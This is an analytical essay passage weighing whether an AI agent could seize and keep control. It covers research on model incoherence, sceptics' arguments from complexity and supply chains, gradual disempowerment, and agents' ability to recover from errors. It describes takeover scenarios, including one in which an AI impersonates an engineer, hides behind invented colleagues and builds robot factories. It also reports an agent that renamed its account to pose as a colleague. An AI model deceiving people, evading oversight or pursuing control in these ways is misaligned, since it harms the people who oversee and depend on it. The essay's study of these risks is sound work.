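Lasting control would take years of effort in one direction, so it also matters whether an agent's failures consistently push in one direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this by splitting error into bias and variance, as with the baker's forecasts. In most of their tests, they gave models each question or programming task at least 30 times. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, meaning disagreement among a model's attempts at the same task. A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0, while one whose mistakes follow no pattern scores 1.

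Incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this by itself, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. Bigger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones they tended to be less coherent, but that trend was noisy.

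Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is some comfort about takeovers, but less than it seems, because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while behaviour becomes steadier. Suppose a small model's error is 10, of which 5 is variance, and a large model's error is 2, of which 1.5 is variance. Incoherence has risen from 50 to 75 per cent, although variance has fallen from 5 to 1.5.

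The main tests also had right answers that training had taught the models to aim for. The results are evidence of how a model fails at the task it was given, but much weaker evidence of how an agent would pursue a bad goal. Hägele and colleagues themselves worry that bias would come to dominate if developers trained capable models towards a badly chosen objective.

Researchers found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers. They consider this impractical for actions, because nobody can reset the world and try again. But an agent can compare 30 draft plans before acting on one.

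### Why control might stay out of reach

Some sceptics argue that conquering the world would require near-top skill in many areas, including strategy, hacking, engineering, persuasion and running large organisations. Hardly anyone is outstanding at more than one or two of these. Suppose an AI needs eight skills and has a one-in-ten chance of being good enough at each. Its chance of being good enough at all eight is one in 100 million if the skills are independent, but one in ten if being good enough at one always means being good enough at the rest.

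General-purpose models are closer to the second case, because a new generation usually improves at most tasks at once. An AI could also use specialised programs for whatever it does badly. The sceptics' better point is that it would have to beat other AI systems as well as people, and some of those systems would be specialised too.

Sokolsky argues in *Contra EY* (2022) that even a brilliant AI would need trial and error in the physical world. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who had imagined an AI ordering proteins by email and using them to build microscopic killing machines. New technologies have usually taken decades. The Wright brothers needed four years to build a working aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Even a pencil depends on loggers, railways, graphite from Sri Lanka and rubber from Indonesia. No factory runs entirely without people,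 and a chip takes 14 to 24 weeks to get through an existing production line. Sokolsky estimates that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots for its supplies.

The 30-year figure is a guess, and it partly reflects the robots of 2022. The historical delays also include years of waiting for money, customers and other inventions. Development can go much faster when the groundwork exists. In Sokolsky's own example, Moderna made its first batch of Covid vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. More importantly, an AI trying to control people doesn't have to replace them. It could rely on their work, as dictators do. Sokolsky's argument therefore works much better against an AI trying to kill everyone and survive than against one trying to be in charge.

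Barak and Edelman make the strongest case, because it doesn't depend on the AI being incompetent. An AI with long-term aims would have to overpower people who by then would have excellent AI tools for short-term work such as programming and monitoring. They imagine a contest between a company run by an AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers. The human-led company might have nearly all the same abilities. It could also borrow some from its rival, as the chess program Stockfish improved by taking ideas from AlphaZero and then overtook programs trained the way AlphaZero was.

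They suggest using such tools to write far more software that is mathematically proven to be secure. That would also help against human criminals, so it is worth doing even if they are wrong about AI. But defenders have to install the tools before an attack, and many organisations can't keep up with ordinary updates. The crude Go program that beat KataGo also shows that the stronger system doesn't always win.

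### Ordinary AI at unusual speed

*Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on the blog Nintil, leaves out the parts of takeover stories that many readers find hardest to believe. The AI it describes has no advanced nanotechnology, can't rapidly redesign itself and is no more persuasive than the best human con artist. Its advantages are speed, a perfect memory and superior planning. It is like a company the size of Google whose employees share their thoughts, forget nothing and think 100 times faster than people.

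In one scenario, the AI pretends to be a reclusive engineer with an inheritance. It registers a company online and hires a chief of staff who never meets the founder. It fills the company's chat with invented colleagues to hide how much work so few people are doing. Then it builds robot factories in several countries.

Each step is something a clever criminal might do, which makes the story more convincing than one about microscopic machines. But the essay defines its AI as having a vastly more accurate world model than a human's, at least in matters that affect competition for resources. It therefore supports the view that an AI could learn enough about the world, rather than the view that simple rules are enough. Its author also accepts that intelligence brings diminishing returns in a noisy world, and is very sceptical of a story in which an AI starts a civil war in Brazil by throwing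 cupcakes at a puppy.

Speed can make up for some lack of foresight, because a fast agent can react to events instead of predicting them. An agent that thinks 100 times faster than a person can do a year's thinking in less than four days. But faster thinking doesn't shorten the 20 weeks a chip can spend on a production line. If a ten-year project is half thinking and half waiting, thinking 100 times faster only cuts it to about five years.

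Copying lets an agent attempt many things at once, although the copies share its blind spots. The essay's author doubts that an AI could spread easily across the internet, because even GPT-3, a model from 2020, needs about 350 gigabytes of memory. Only large data centres could run many copies of a larger model. A reviewer of the essay cited a simulation in which training a large model on computers spread over eight cities and three continents was at most 3.5 times slower. So distance hinders this kind of computing more than it prevents it, and a lot depends on how well a few companies guard their data centres.

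The company scenario is weakest at the end. The author concedes that somebody would eventually notice a factory run entirely by human-level robots, but doesn't explain how the AI would stay in charge after that.

### Losing control without a planner

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without such a scheme. It argues that governments and companies mostly serve people today partly because they need them. Workers produce goods, spend their wages on them, and pay the taxes that fund the state. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour.

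If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose to companies that don't. Wages shrink, so consumers have less say in what the economy produces. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and strikes stop working. The companies can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder to reverse any of this. If labour's share of income fell by 5 per cent a year, it would drop from 60 per cent to 10 per cent in about 35 years, without falling more than three percentage points in any year.

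This scenario is a passive loss of control, in which every AI system could be doing exactly what its owner asked and nobody has to predict anything beyond next year's profits. The argument from complexity therefore doesn't apply to it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes things worse. They show a society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, although resistance has often changed the course of new technologies. This is a good criticism of the scenario as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and stop the process, and they reply that each pressure undermines the defences against the others. Their reply is most convincing late in the process, when people have already lost their economic leverage. Early on, a government still needs its citizens' work and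 taxes, so voters and unions have a lot to bargain with. Even so, Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

### Can an agent repair its mistakes?

The 61 per cent chance at the start assumes the agent repairs nine mistakes in ten. If it repaired only half, the 500-step plan would succeed about 8 per cent of the time.

Some evidence suggests that agents are bad at this. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72 per cent of them, the agents had evidence against the original error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. When agents did respond, they never removed the fault. In an example from another data set, an agent in a simulated software company had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent renamed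 its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply.

But all 95 runs in the study failed, so it leaves out every mistake that an agent fixed in time and can't be used to estimate how often agents recover. As a better test, Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths, repeating each version, and planting errors to see whether the agent recovers.

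An agent scheming against people can also make mistakes that it can't fix, however skilled it is. If it sends a message that reveals the plot, it can't undo the damage the way it can rewrite faulty code. The more its plan depends on secrecy, the less its ability to fix ordinary errors will help.

### Who adapts faster?

A failed takeover would warn everyone, and governments would tighten security and spend more on safety research, making the next attempt harder. But if an agent waits to become stronger, newer AI systems may overtake it. If each rogue system faces 1,000 equally capable systems that work for people, making every system more capable doesn't obviously help the rogue one.

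This works only if people notice the warnings and act on them. In the recorded incidents, a security team shut agents down about an hour after spotting strange traffic, but a false tip to the police went undetected for 72 days. Defenders can sometimes repair software within hours, while a new law may take years. An agent is therefore likely to do better when its opponents have to change an institution than when they only have to change code.

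### Whose problem is complexity?

In a single attack, complexity often hurts the defender more than the attacker. The attacker needs only one weakness and can choose the target and the moment, while the defender has to protect a system that perhaps nobody fully understands. This is a serious objection to the idea that complexity naturally protects us.

An agent that had taken control would have to guard its data centres, power supply and human helpers for as long as it wanted to rule, while people would choose when and where to strike. If people made 20 independent attempts a year to regain control, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, they would have about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding within ten years. But the attempts would not be independent, because the agent would learn from the ones that failed. It might also disarm or kill people, and then it would no longer have to predict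 what they would do.

In the gradual scenario, people might never make those attempts, because no AI would have seized power and many people would depend on the systems they would have to switch off.
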